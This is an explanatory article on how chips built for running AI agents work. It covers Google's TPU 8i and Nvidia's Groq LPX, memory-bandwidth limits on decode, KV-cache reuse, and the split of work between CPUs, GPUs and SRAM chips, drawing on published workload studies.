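# Chips built for AI agents and their effect on the pace of AI progress

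## What does a computer do while an AI agent works?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a command on a computer, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the task ends. The best-known agents are coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Chipmakers have begun to design hardware for this work. In April 2026, Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* presented two new chips, including the TPU 8i, which is meant for running agents. Only three months earlier, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reported that neither of the two mainstream families of AI chips included one designed solely for running language models. The chips sold for that job were cut-down training hardware.

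How much a new chip can help an agent depends on what limits the agent's speed. For most of an agent's working time, the limit is how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory.

### One turn of a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The program around the model, called the harness, places this request after standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the machine (the current folder and the type of command line). Together, these form the context. Software splits this text into tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and replaces each with an integer because a model computes only with numbers.

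The model processes the context and writes its response, also in tokens. In Bolin's example, it first writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a short piece of structured text that specifies the command line as the tool and gives the command to print the README. The model cannot run commands itself, so the harness extracts the call and has an ordinary processor execute it. In this case, that processor is in the programmer's own machine, while the model runs in a data centre. The harness then appends the printed file to the context and sends the longer text back to the model, which may make another tool call or finish with a message to the user.

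Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, call one such round, a tool call and its result, a turn. (Bolin uses the word for everything between the user's request and the final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls.)

The agent's work doesn't change the model. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into output. Inference is any later use of the finished model, and all of an agent's work is inference. Whatever the agent has found out about the README exists only in the context. Training and inference also place different demands on a computer. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, estimates that training a model of 13 billion weights takes about 40 gigabytes of memory for the weights, 100 for the records of the procedure that adjusts them and 2,500 for intermediate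 results. Inference needs one copy of the weights, 26 gigabytes, plus a store for the context. In training, only the total volume of work per second matters, but the delay before each token also matters in inference because somebody is usually waiting for it.

### The processors and their memory

The processor that printed the README is a CPU. It has a modest number of fast cores that can follow any program through all its branches, as compilers, test suites and shell commands require. The model runs on an accelerator, a chip that is much less flexible but can do a vast number of multiplications at once. The most common accelerators are GPUs, which were first developed for computer graphics. Google's accelerators, called TPUs, are built around a unit that multiplies matrices (grids of numbers), the operation that makes up most of the computation in running a language model.

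An accelerator needs a CPU beside it to prepare data and hand out work. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) say in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that Google put its own Axion CPUs into the new machines so that the TPUs would not stall while the host prepared their data. An agent therefore depends on CPUs both next to the accelerator and wherever its tools run.

Accelerators have two main kinds of memory. SRAM is on the chip itself and is very fast, but there is little of it. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. It holds much more than SRAM but is slower. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM and 288 gigabytes of HBM, 750 times as much. If a model's weights fill tens of gigabytes, they have to be stored in HBM, and the chip must move them from there to its arithmetic units every time the model runs.

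### Reading in bulk, writing one token at a time

Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the accelerator processes the input tokens together, since they all already exist. It uses each weight it reads from memory for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the speed of arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates how long the input must be for this to happen on the TPU v5e, an older Google chip. The chip can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With two-byte weights, each input token requires one operation per byte read, so about 240 tokens, at most a page of text, are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

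Decode is the phase in which the model writes its output. Each new token depends on the one before, so the model has to run once per token. With a single agent, the chip uses each weight it reads from HBM for only one token. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that most of the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for weights. Decode accounts for most of an agent's running time in the measurements of Yuan and colleagues.

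Decode would be far slower without the KV cache. For each token, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to process all later tokens. They do not change, so the accelerator stores them instead of processing the whole context again for every token it writes. For Llama 2, an older model with 13 billion weights, the cache for a context of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 gigabytes of memory. Later designs need much less. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 1.1 gigabytes for some 32,000 tokens in a model with 31 billion weights. That is about a twenty-fourth as much per token, though a factor of two comes from storing each number in one byte rather than the two used in the Llama calculation.

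The cache can also carry over from one turn to the next. A harness such as Codex adds text only at the end, so the old context is an exact prefix of the new one and prefill only has to process the added text. If an agent works for 50 turns and its context grows by 1,000 tokens in each, the accelerator processes 50,000 input tokens over the task if it reuses the cache, and 1,275,000 if it starts over each turn. The prefix must match exactly, however. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which forced the computer to redo work.

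### The limit on speed

In decode a token takes at least as long as it takes to read the necessary bytes from memory. This gives the basic limit:

speed per user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read for each token

Speed per user is the number of output tokens one agent receives per second, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory delivers per second. If a model has 31 billion weights, the size of the largest Gemma 4, and each weight is stored in one byte, the chip must read 31 gigabytes for every token. The HBM of a TPU 8i delivers 8,601 gigabytes per second, enough for at most 277 tokens per second. Faster arithmetic would not raise this limit, because the chip does only two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. By Google's peak figure, which applies to four-bit numbers, it could do more than a thousand operations in the time one byte takes to arrive.

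The calculation assumes that the chip reads every weight once per token, that each pass through the model yields one token, and that the KV cache is small enough to ignore. For a single agent, including 1.1 gigabytes of cache lowers the cap only from 277 to 268. The other two assumptions matter more. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the chip reads only some of the weights. The Gemma 4 model of this type has 26 billion weights but uses 3.8 billion for any one token, which puts the cap for a single agent above 2,200. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from one reading of the weights. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together, much as in prefill. Google supplies a 500-million-weight model to draft tokens for the 31-billion-weight Gemma.

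Developers can also choose how many bytes to use per weight. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives 19.2 gigabytes for a version of the same model with roughly four bits per weight, and at that size the cap on the same chip is 448. Software and model design can therefore make a model a good deal faster without new hardware.

Real machines also lose time in ways the formula leaves out. An operator can spread a model over several chips to combine their bandwidths, but the chips must then exchange intermediate results. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* cites a fixed delay of 30 microseconds for one common kind of exchange on an Nvidia machine with H100 GPUs, even when the message is a single byte. In a model with 80 layers and one exchange per layer, that would come to 2.4 milliseconds per token, a serious loss when each token takes 3.6 milliseconds at the cap of 277 tokens per second.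 *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that the time to load the weights is often within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time if the chip serves few users at once and communicates little.

Few operators would give a whole chip to one agent. Instead, they batch agents together, so the chip reads each weight once and applies it to the next token of many agents in the same pass. This steeply raises throughput, the total number of tokens per second for all users. But the chip must also read each agent's own KV cache, so each pass takes longer and each agent gets its tokens more slowly. The following upper limits for the 31-billion-weight model on one TPU 8i are calculated from the formula with the cache included, not measured, and assume that every agent has a context of about 32,000 tokens.

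| Agents on the chip | Bytes read per pass (GB) | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Throughput (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.1 | 268 | 268 |
| 16 | 48.6 | 177 | 2,832 |
| 64 | 101.4 | 85 | 5,429 |
| 128 | 171.8 | 50 | 6,408 |

With 64 agents the chip produces about twenty times as many tokens as with one, so each token costs about a twentieth as much, but each agent works at less than a third of the speed. A claim that a chip is "faster" is therefore unclear unless it specifies total output or the speed of each agent. A chip's arithmetic rating is not enough to judge its speed either, because speed also depends on memory bandwidth. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs (for 64-bit numbers) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening.

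### A better model, a faster one and a busier one

If the operator moves the same model to Nvidia's Vera Rubin R200, whose memory Tom's Hardware lists at 22 terabytes per second, the cap for a lone agent rises from 277 to about 710. The agent adds the diagram to the README sooner, but the diagram is no better because the model's weights and context are the same.

A model can become more capable without running faster. By the formula, the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, would run slightly faster on any given chip than its Gemma 4 successor. Yet *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives scores of 29.1% for the old model and 80.0% for the new one on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers and Gemma 3 does not. Some of the improvement therefore requires extra tokens, so hardware speed may still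 matter to capability.

A third, separate effect is wider use. If tokens become cheaper, a company may run a thousand agents instead of a hundred. That can matter a great deal to the economy even if no single agent can do a task it couldn't do before.

Chip announcements tend to mix claims about speed, use and capability. In its launch text, Google claims that the TPU 8i removes waiting (speed), serves many agents "swarming" together (use), and helps deliver solutions for "the most challenging tasks", which hints at capability. Google Cloud's firm figure, 80% better inference performance per dollar than the previous generation, is only about price.

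Two measures of AI capability are in common use. The first is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the length of task at which an agent built on a given model should succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale. A model ranks higher the better it does on the harder benchmarks.

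A time horizon of four hours refers to four hours of human labour, not to how long an agent can work alone. The agent usually finishes the same work much faster (METR, 2026). A faster chip would shorten the agent's working time without changing its horizon, with one small exception. METR limits its agents' time as well as their tokens, so a model on very slow hardware could in principle fail a task that it would otherwise have finished.

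## How do agents' demands differ from those of chatbots and of training?

After a chatbot answers, it waits for a person to read and reply, whereas an agent's next input usually comes from a tool, often within seconds. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) used records of 121 million model calls to compare two Microsoft 365 services, an agent that researches questions and an enterprise chat assistant. For each user request, the research agent called its models 9.4 times on average and the chat assistant 2.5 times. The chat assistant also uses tools, so the difference between the agent and a chatbot without tools is probably larger.

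The research agent's context also grows as it works. Its median length rose from about 9,800 tokens at the first call to 68,000 at the thirtieth. Input made up at least 98% of all tokens in both services, so they differ more in how much of that input the accelerator has processed before. The KV cache supplied 80% of the research agent's input and 27% of the chat assistant's. Some of this gap may come from Microsoft's routing, because 64% of the chat calls went to a different model from the call before, and one model generally can't use another's cache.

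Agents can also benefit more than chatbots from faster output. A chatbot that already writes faster than its user reads gains little from writing faster still. But people don't read most of what an agent writes, and each call usually has to finish before the next can start, so small delays add up. For this reason, *CacheWise* (2026), a study of coding agents, aims to reduce the completion time of the whole session rather than the delay of a single request.

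### Where the model's time goes

Yuan and colleagues measured agents on a small scale, where they could time every step. They ran Claude Code with two open models, Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) and Qwen3.6 (27 billion), on a server with two H100 GPUs. They tested each model with and without its reasoning mode on five benchmarks covering data analysis, software engineering, command-line work and general assistant tasks (GAIA).

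In most of these combinations, the agent averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task. The exception was Gemma without reasoning, which averaged 109 turns on one data benchmark and took 786 in one run. It took this many because it got stuck retrying file edits, and 95% of its 2,757 attempts failed. With reasoning, the average fell to 18. Failed runs also usually had longer contexts. On the command-line benchmark, Qwen with reasoning averaged 79,000 tokens of context when it failed and 44,000 when it succeeded. How much hardware an agent needs therefore depends partly on how good its model is.

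The cache supplied between 84.6% and 99.5% of the input. Total input was 54 to 560 times as long as the output, but the newly added input was only 1.5 to 7.3 times as long as the output. Prefill processes that little text quickly, so decode took 91.0–98.6% of the model's time.

Yuan and colleagues got these results with small models on a machine they deliberately kept from running out of memory. Production records support their finding on cache reuse but show decode taking a smaller share of the time. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 11.7 million requests from an agent platform. The platform has more than 10,000 GPUs and runs leading open models such as GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The median request had 70,000 tokens of input and 188 of output, and the median share of input from the cache was 98.1%. In the busiest sessions, which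 produced 86% of all output, decode took 76.1% of the time. This figure counts any wait before the first output token as prefill, so queues may explain part of the difference from the benchmark.

### When the cache is lost

A cache can be reused only while it is still in memory. When memory fills up, the serving software evicts some agents' caches, and the accelerator must process an evicted agent's whole context again when that agent returns. Yuan and colleagues triggered these evictions by running more and more agents at once with the Qwen model.

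| Benchmark | Agents at once | Input from cache | Output tokens/s per request | Prefill time per request (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 15 | 98.9% | 30.1 | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20 | 16.8% | 17.0 | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 25 | 19.2% | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| DABstep | 5 | 98.5% | 34.1 | 0.4 |
| DABstep | 10 | 25.2% | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| DABstep | 15 | 26.6% | 14.8 | 3.1 |

Adding five agents eliminated most of the reuse of stored context on Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark. Even then, prefill took less than a tenth of each request's time. Decode slowed more, because the same GPUs had to reprocess evicted contexts while other agents waited for their next token. If every agent were generating at once, total output on Terminal-Bench would fall from about 450 tokens per second with 15 agents to 260 with 25. On DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, the same calculation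 gives a rise from 171 to 222 tokens per second and then no further gain. Part of the slowdown per agent on DABstep comes simply from sharing a chip.

Commercial services lose caches too, mostly when people pause. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about eight months of logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The cache supplied 95.7% of the input overall, 97.5% when a tool result prompted the call and 84.4% when a person did. The rate was lower for people because they often take longer to read, think and type than the provider keeps the cache. Accelerators processed 3.8 times as many tokens because of lost caches as they did for new text.

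Cached input can also go unused because the next call goes to a different deployment (one running copy of a model). In the Microsoft research agent, 88.9% of the input was already in the cache when calls stayed on the same deployment, compared with 29.0% when the next call to the same model went to another deployment in the region. Such moves made up only 2% of calls, but extra memory on each chip would not prevent the loss.

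### How long the tools take

The studies disagree most about tools. Yuan and colleagues found that tools took between 2% and 28.7% of an agent's running time, with the maximum on GAIA. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) put tool work on the CPU at up to 88%, though one of their results reaches 89%.

The choice of tasks explains much of this. The 89% comes from a system that answers questions by exhaustively searching 115 gigabytes of web text on the CPU. A fixed program runs one search and then calls the model once, so the system is hardly an agent in the sense used here. The 88% comes from a chemistry agent that computes the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules. With medium-sized molecules, the model took more than half the time. In a third system, which sends its calculations to an online calculator, the model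 took 77–88%.

Raj and colleagues' nearest match to Claude Code is a coding agent, whose results are much closer to those of Yuan and colleagues. On a machine with an RTX Pro 6000 GPU, running commands and Python programs took 25% or 38% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On a machine with the faster H200, the share rose to as much as 65%, largely because the model finished sooner. The machines also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not account for all of the change. The tools' share falls when the model writes more. In Yuan and colleagues' runs with reasoning switched on, 29–68% of the output was reasoning, which lengthened the model's part of the work.

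Everyday use falls between the two studies. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, tools took 59.8% of the time between a developer's request and the agent's final reply, but the median step had 4.9 seconds of model time and 0.1 seconds of tool time. The total is high because of a few slow calls. The 4% of tool calls that lasted more than a minute used 85% of all tool time. The platform that Zheng and colleagues studied has a similar pattern. In 12% of the tasks that ran as a simple chain of requests, a single pause between two requests took up more than half the task, and these tasks accounted for 41% of the total duration of all such chains. The model therefore determines the speed of most turns, even though tools and other waits can take up most of the total time.

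Tool time is also a poor measure of CPU work. Of the 342 hours that the timed Codex tools ran, 304 went to a tool that often just waits for an earlier command to finish. Those commands may have been using a CPU or waiting for something else, and the logs do not show which. On GAIA, Gemma with reasoning spent about 15 hours fetching web pages and less than one hour running shell commands, based on the number of calls and their average length. A faster CPU would not shorten the time spent waiting for a website to respond. Yuan and colleagues also count the work of a subagent, a second agent that the first one starts, as tool time, although a model does much of that work.

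### Training

Training is closer to prefill than to decode because the text already exists, so arithmetic speed is usually the main limit. The other main limit is the links between chips, because developers spread a large training run over thousands of accelerators. Commonly, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the groups must combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. For a model with 13 billion weights and two bytes per correction, each copy contributes 26 gigabytes at every step.

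Ordinary training on text has no use for a KV cache that lasts for minutes or hours, and it doesn't stop for tools or people. Its load is also steady, whereas weekday requests on the platform of Zheng and colleagues fell at night to less than a fifth of their daytime level, so an operator who buys enough hardware for the day has spare capacity at night. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model learns from its own complete attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and producing them is inference with much the same demands as running an agent.

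### What agents need from hardware

Agents need fast decode above all, and adding chips of the same speed does little for a single agent unless they can share the work of producing each token. Of the requests that Zheng and colleagues recorded, 77.6% came from tasks that formed a simple chain. Where the work branched, only 0.2% of the pairs of requests that could have overlapped did. Decode also has to stay fast as the context grows. In the Codex logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of input to 55 with 185,000. Having to read a larger cache for every token would cause such a decline, but the decline in these logs could have other causes.

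The model should also restart quickly after each tool call. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a Codex step waits 3.1 seconds for its first token. At the median decode speed of 61 tokens per second, the median output of 184 tokens takes about 3.0 seconds to write. Combining medians this way is rough, but it suggests that a typical step spends about as long waiting for its first token as writing its output. Faster decode would not shorten that wait. Better chips could shorten the prefill part of it, but queueing and routing delays depend mainly on the operator's software and spare capacity.

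CPU capacity matters most when many agents run at once. Raj and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 64 to 128 on machines with 64 and 72 CPU cores. The average model call took 6–18% longer, while the average command took 50–90% longer. An operator who adds GPUs without adding CPU cores may therefore leave the GPUs idle while test suites run.

Finally, agents need memory to hold their caches while they are idle. Arya and colleagues estimate that keeping the cache of every open research session from its first call to its last would take 502 terabytes at the peak, more than the combined memory of 6,000 H100 GPUs. The model would be running for only 5.6% of that time. The estimate uses the cache layout of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights because Microsoft's models are confidential. Using the largest Gemma 4 model's cache instead would make the estimate about a tenth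 as large. The long idle periods do not depend on the cache layout, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports the same pattern in a day of records from three other deployed agents.

Some of this memory can be slower. Pauses between a user's requests made up 7% of the gaps in the Microsoft research sessions but 93% of the idle time. Deleting caches after an hour without use would cut peak memory use from 502 to 141 terabytes and raise the share of calls that must reread their context only from 4.1% to 4.5%. Operators could also keep caches close to the accelerator while agents wait for tools and move them to cheaper memory while agents wait for people. In a simulation with a tenth of the memory needed in the busiest hour, ordinary eviction forced 63% of calls to reread their context. Compressing idle caches to four bits per number instead of deleting them reduced that share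 to 14%.

Chip designers have to trade fast decode against room for caches, because the fastest memory is also the smallest. With Gemma 4's compact format, the cache of a median research session would take up roughly 2.9 gigabytes, more than seven times the SRAM on a TPU 8i, even if none of that SRAM held model weights.

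## How do the new accelerators speed up an agent's output?

Designers can speed up decode with faster memory or faster links between the chips that share a model. Google's TPU 8i improves both and keeps the weights in HBM. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX has no HBM and spreads the weights over many small chips, so it depends much more on its links.

### Google's inference chip and its training sibling

Gupta and Mugazambi list the specifications of the TPU 8i and of the TPU 8t, which Google designed for training.

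| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, four-bit numbers (petaflops) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 |
| SRAM (MB) | 128 | 384 |
| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Special unit | SparseCore | Collectives Acceleration Engine |

Google's inference chip, the 8i, has a fifth less arithmetic capacity than its training chip, the 8t, and about a third more memory bandwidth. At Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, Google's engineers said this was because inference needs more HBM and more SRAM for each unit of arithmetic, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). By the formula for decode, moving a 31-gigabyte model from an 8t to an 8i raises a single agent's maximum speed from 211 to 277 tokens per second. Any larger gain has to come from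 the SRAM, the network or the special unit.

Google says it sized the SRAM for the KV caches of reasoning models and that a model's "active working set" can stay on the chip. This can hold for short contexts, but the operator has to spread a long context's cache over several chips. The benefit of keeping the cache on the chip also depends on how many agents share the machine. For one agent with 32,000 tokens of context, Gemma 4's cache makes up only about 3% of the bytes the chip reads per token. For 64 such agents, the share is 69%, but their caches would fill the SRAM of more than 180 chips.

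When a model runs on many chips, the network between them affects its speed. A torus is a grid in which every row, column and stack closes into a ring. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip travels halfway round each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Such long paths do little harm in ordinary training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but in a mixture-of-experts model the sub-network that a token needs may be on any chip. The Boardfly network puts four chips on a board, joins eight boards into a group and connects up to 36 groups through optical switches. Google gives its longest path as seven hops, which is consistent with three hops inside the first group, one between groups and three inside the last. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 50% better latency for communication-heavy work.

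A later Google product nearly isolates the network's effect. The TPU 8tx, a system for confidential inference, has the same silicon as the 8t training chip but uses Boardfly. Kumari's *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips* reports Google's claim that the 8tx has up to two times lower latency than the 8t. With the same silicon in both, more SRAM or faster HBM cannot explain the difference. However, the 8tx also has different CPUs, and the claimed figure is a best case.

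Google's remaining change is the Collectives Acceleration Engine, which combines partial results computed by several cores or chips. The machine has to finish this step, called a collective operation, before it can go on. The engine sits beside the network hardware at the edge of the chip, so the data no longer have to travel to the main processing area, and the chip avoids some accesses to HBM. Google claims that this makes collective operations on the chip up to five times faster. The effect on the total time for a token is smaller. If these operations took 30% of that time, making them five times faster would raise the agent's speed by about 32%.

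### Weights in SRAM

Nvidia obtained the design of the LPX through a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq in December 2025. The LPX is a rack of 256 chips, which Nvidia calls LPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform*, an LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, while a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. The LPU can read its memory almost seven times as fast, but it holds less than a five-hundredth as much.

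The appeal of SRAM is clearest for large models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the limit for a model with 70 billion two-byte weights at a few tens of tokens per second on any single device with HBM, and gives this as the reason designers turned to SRAM. The same formula gives about 157 tokens per second for the newer Rubin, which is still far below what an LPU's bandwidth would allow if the model fit in its memory.

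A large model's weights don't fit in one LPU's SRAM, so they have to be spread across many chips. A model with 31 billion one-byte weights needs about 62 LPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) estimates that a large mixture-of-experts model needs more than a thousand, in several racks. The whole LPX rack has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, less than half the HBM of one Rubin GPU. The rack also has 12 terabytes of DDR5, ordinary server memory, but DDR5 is much slower, and fetching weights from it for every token would erase SRAM's advantage.

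Because the weights are spread across so many chips, the chips must exchange many small pieces of data to produce each token. Nvidia divides the time for an exchange into a fixed delay before the first bit moves and the time to move the data. During the fixed delay, ordinary systems choose a link, prepare both ends and settle conflicts with other messages. The LPX moves data in units of 320 bytes, each of which takes about 23 nanoseconds at the rated speed of a single link. Tom's Hardware gives the latency from chip to chip as 350 nanoseconds. Faster links would therefore save little time, and the designers concentrated on the fixed delay.

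They shortened it by planning every transfer in advance. The compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chips, has information about all the computing units, memory and links. Before the model runs, it schedules the clock tick on which each chip sends each piece of data, the link the data take, and the tick on which the receiving chip uses them. The chips therefore don't need to request data, confirm that they are ready or wait for a free link. The compiler also lets a chip send each 320-byte piece as soon as that piece is ready, while the rest of the same matrix multiplication continues.

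A timetable like this requires chips whose timing is exactly predictable. Ordinary processors use caches, reorder instructions and guess which way a program will branch, which makes them faster on average but harder to predict. The LPU does none of this. Each LPU also runs on its own clock, and clocks drift apart, so the links between chips correct for the drift and keep hundreds of chips on the same timetable (Nvidia says thousands are possible). Nvidia's engineers also use the timetable to predict where the chip will get hot and spread the heat, which yields 10–11% more performance within the same thermal limit.

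### From a million tokens per second to 3,400

The 256 LPUs together read 38.4 petabytes (38,400 terabytes) per second, which Nvidia rounds up to 40. By the decode formula, a 31-gigabyte model could produce 1.24 million tokens per second for a single agent. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, measured 3,431 tokens per second with the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 and a context of 100,000 tokens.

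At the measured speed, each token takes 291 microseconds. Reading all the weights would take 0.8 microseconds at full bandwidth, and the arithmetic would take about 0.2 microseconds at the rack's peak rate. The KV cache doesn't explain the difference, because the speed was practically the same, at 3,382 tokens per second, with a context a tenth as long. The system also wasn't dividing its time among users, because Artificial Analysis sent it one request at a time.

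Most of the time must therefore go to steps that have to happen in sequence. Each layer of a language model needs the result of the layer before. Within a layer, attention uses the KV cache to relate the new token to earlier ones, and then the feed-forward part, using most of the layer's weights, processes the new token independently of the earlier ones. Gemma 4 has 60 layers (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*). If all 256 chips share every layer equally, each chip reads its share of a layer, about two megabytes, in 13 nanoseconds, but then needs 350 nanoseconds to get a result to another chip.

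These delays alone rule out a million tokens per second. If the chips exchange results twice per layer, after attention and after the feed-forward part, and each exchange takes a single hop, the 120 exchanges per token take 42 microseconds. That caps the speed at about 24,000 tokens per second, even if reading memory and doing arithmetic take no time. Real exchanges take longer, because an LPU has only 96 links and cannot connect directly to all 255 others. With the 30-microsecond delay for H100 GPUs, the same 120 exchanges would take 3.6 milliseconds, which would cap the speed at 278 tokens per second however fast the memory was.

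If each chip handled its own share of the layers and passed the result on, the chips would avoid most exchanges, but only one chip at a time would read weights for a given agent. At 150 terabytes per second, reading 31 gigabytes in sequence takes 207 microseconds, which limits the speed to about 4,800 tokens per second. A rack's combined bandwidth speeds up a single agent only to the extent that many chips can work on the same layer at once, which is why the delay between chips is so important.

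The measured speed of 3,431 tokens per second is lower than even this second limit, although Nvidia says the system did split layers across chips. Hops between chips that lack a direct link and waits inside each chip probably account for some of the difference, but Nvidia gives no breakdown. It also doesn't say whether a draft model helped in this test, but one may have, because the system's speed varied between questions. On a set of coding questions, its median speed was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the answers came at more than 5,520. A machine with a fixed timetable should run at nearly the same speed whatever the question, whereas drafting works better on predictable text. If the system did use drafts, each pass through the large model took longer than 291 microseconds, and the hardware was even further from its memory limit.

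At Hot Chips, Nvidia showed a demonstration running at 10,996 tokens per second, a figure it called self-reported. That is less than 1% of the speed the memory would allow.

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and Sankaralingam, 2025), a study by Nvidia's own researchers, had anticipated the problem. It calculated the limits of decode on various designs and found that high memory bandwidth is wasted unless the delays for combining results are around one microsecond. Hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second per user, but more than 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. The LPX demonstration fits this forecast, since Gemma 4 is small by current standards. For a single agent running such a model, doubling the SRAM bandwidth in a future LPU would therefore add little speed, while halving the delay between chips could add a lot. Larger models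 need more bandwidth, but they also need more chips, which must be coordinated.

### Sharing the work with GPUs

Davies and colleagues also found that designs based on DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, deliver more tokens per dollar and per watt than SRAM designs. Using a rack of SRAM chips for work that doesn't need its speed is therefore expensive. Nvidia sells the LPX as an addition to its NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The NVL72 has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, about 160 times the amount of SRAM in an LPX rack.

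The two kinds of chip balance arithmetic and memory very differently. Tschand and colleagues calculate that a Rubin GPU can do 758 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while an LPU-type chip can do 8.2. Decode for a lone agent needs only about two operations per byte, so the LPU suits it much better, but the LPU has little arithmetic capacity to spare for prefill. Disaggregation is an attempt to use this difference by running each part of inference on the type of chip that suits it. Nvidia describes three ways to do this.

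The simplest method is to separate prefill from decode. The GPUs process the input, build the KV cache and send it to the LPX once per turn. The LPX then generates the whole output. This also keeps one agent's long prefill from delaying other agents' tokens, a problem Yuan and colleagues measured on shared GPUs. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) describes the method as already standard between groups of ordinary GPUs. The drawback on the LPX is that the weights and the caches of all active agents have to fit into SRAM. With Gemma 4's weights loaded, one rack has 97 gigabytes free, enough for the caches of at most 88 agents with 32,000 tokens of context each. A model with a trillion weights would need about four racks for the weights alone, even at four bits per weight.

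If the caches are too big for SRAM, the operator can instead split each layer between the GPUs and the LPX. For each new token, the GPUs run the attention part of a layer on the caches in their HBM and send the result to the LPX. The LPX runs the feed-forward part with weights from SRAM and sends its result back for the next layer. The LPX no longer has to store caches, and its weights take up the same space however long the context becomes.

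The price is a constant exchange between the racks. For DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model, Hadidi counts 116 crossings per token. To keep both racks busy, the operator can divide the agents into batches, so that the GPUs work on one batch while the LPX works on another. Hadidi's formula for the time between an agent's tokens, in a model whose layers are all alike, is:

time per token = layers × max(batches × slowest stage, attention + transfer out + feed-forward + transfer back)

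All the times on the right are for one batch in one layer. With enough batches, the slowest stage is always busy and determines the speed. But the time can never fall below the second term, because each agent has to wait for the full round trip. Hadidi estimates that a hop on the wider network between racks takes four microseconds. At that rate, the 116 crossings take 0.46 milliseconds, which would limit an agent to about 2,200 tokens per second. At the 400 tokens per second that Nvidia advertises for trillion-weight models, each token can take up to 2.5 milliseconds, which leaves enough time for the crossings.

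A model's design can reduce the number of crossings. In Gemma 4, 10 of the 60 layers attend to the whole context. The other 50 attend to the latest 1,024 tokens, so their caches stay small. Tschand and colleagues propose running these 50 layers entirely on the SRAM chips, which would cut the crossings per token from 120 to 20. They calculate that, on Rubin GPUs with LPX racks, this type of split reaches 1.2 to 1.5 times the speed per user of the best alternatives. These results come from a model of the hardware, and most of the team works at Nvidia. In Nvidia's description of the LPX, data already crosses between racks only at full-attention layers.

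It is still disputed whether splitting decode is worthwhile, though the technique works in practice. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes what may be one of the first production-quality systems of this kind, and Hadidi cites a ByteDance report of one with nearly 10,000 GPUs. *FastAFD* (2026) finds a particular advantage in moving the feed-forward part to SRAM chips. In a system made only of GPUs, some of them (11–33% in one setting with speculative decoding) have to do feed-forward work and can't hold caches. Moving this work to other accelerators would free these GPUs to hold caches, and very fast accelerators would also remove the need to alternate between batches.

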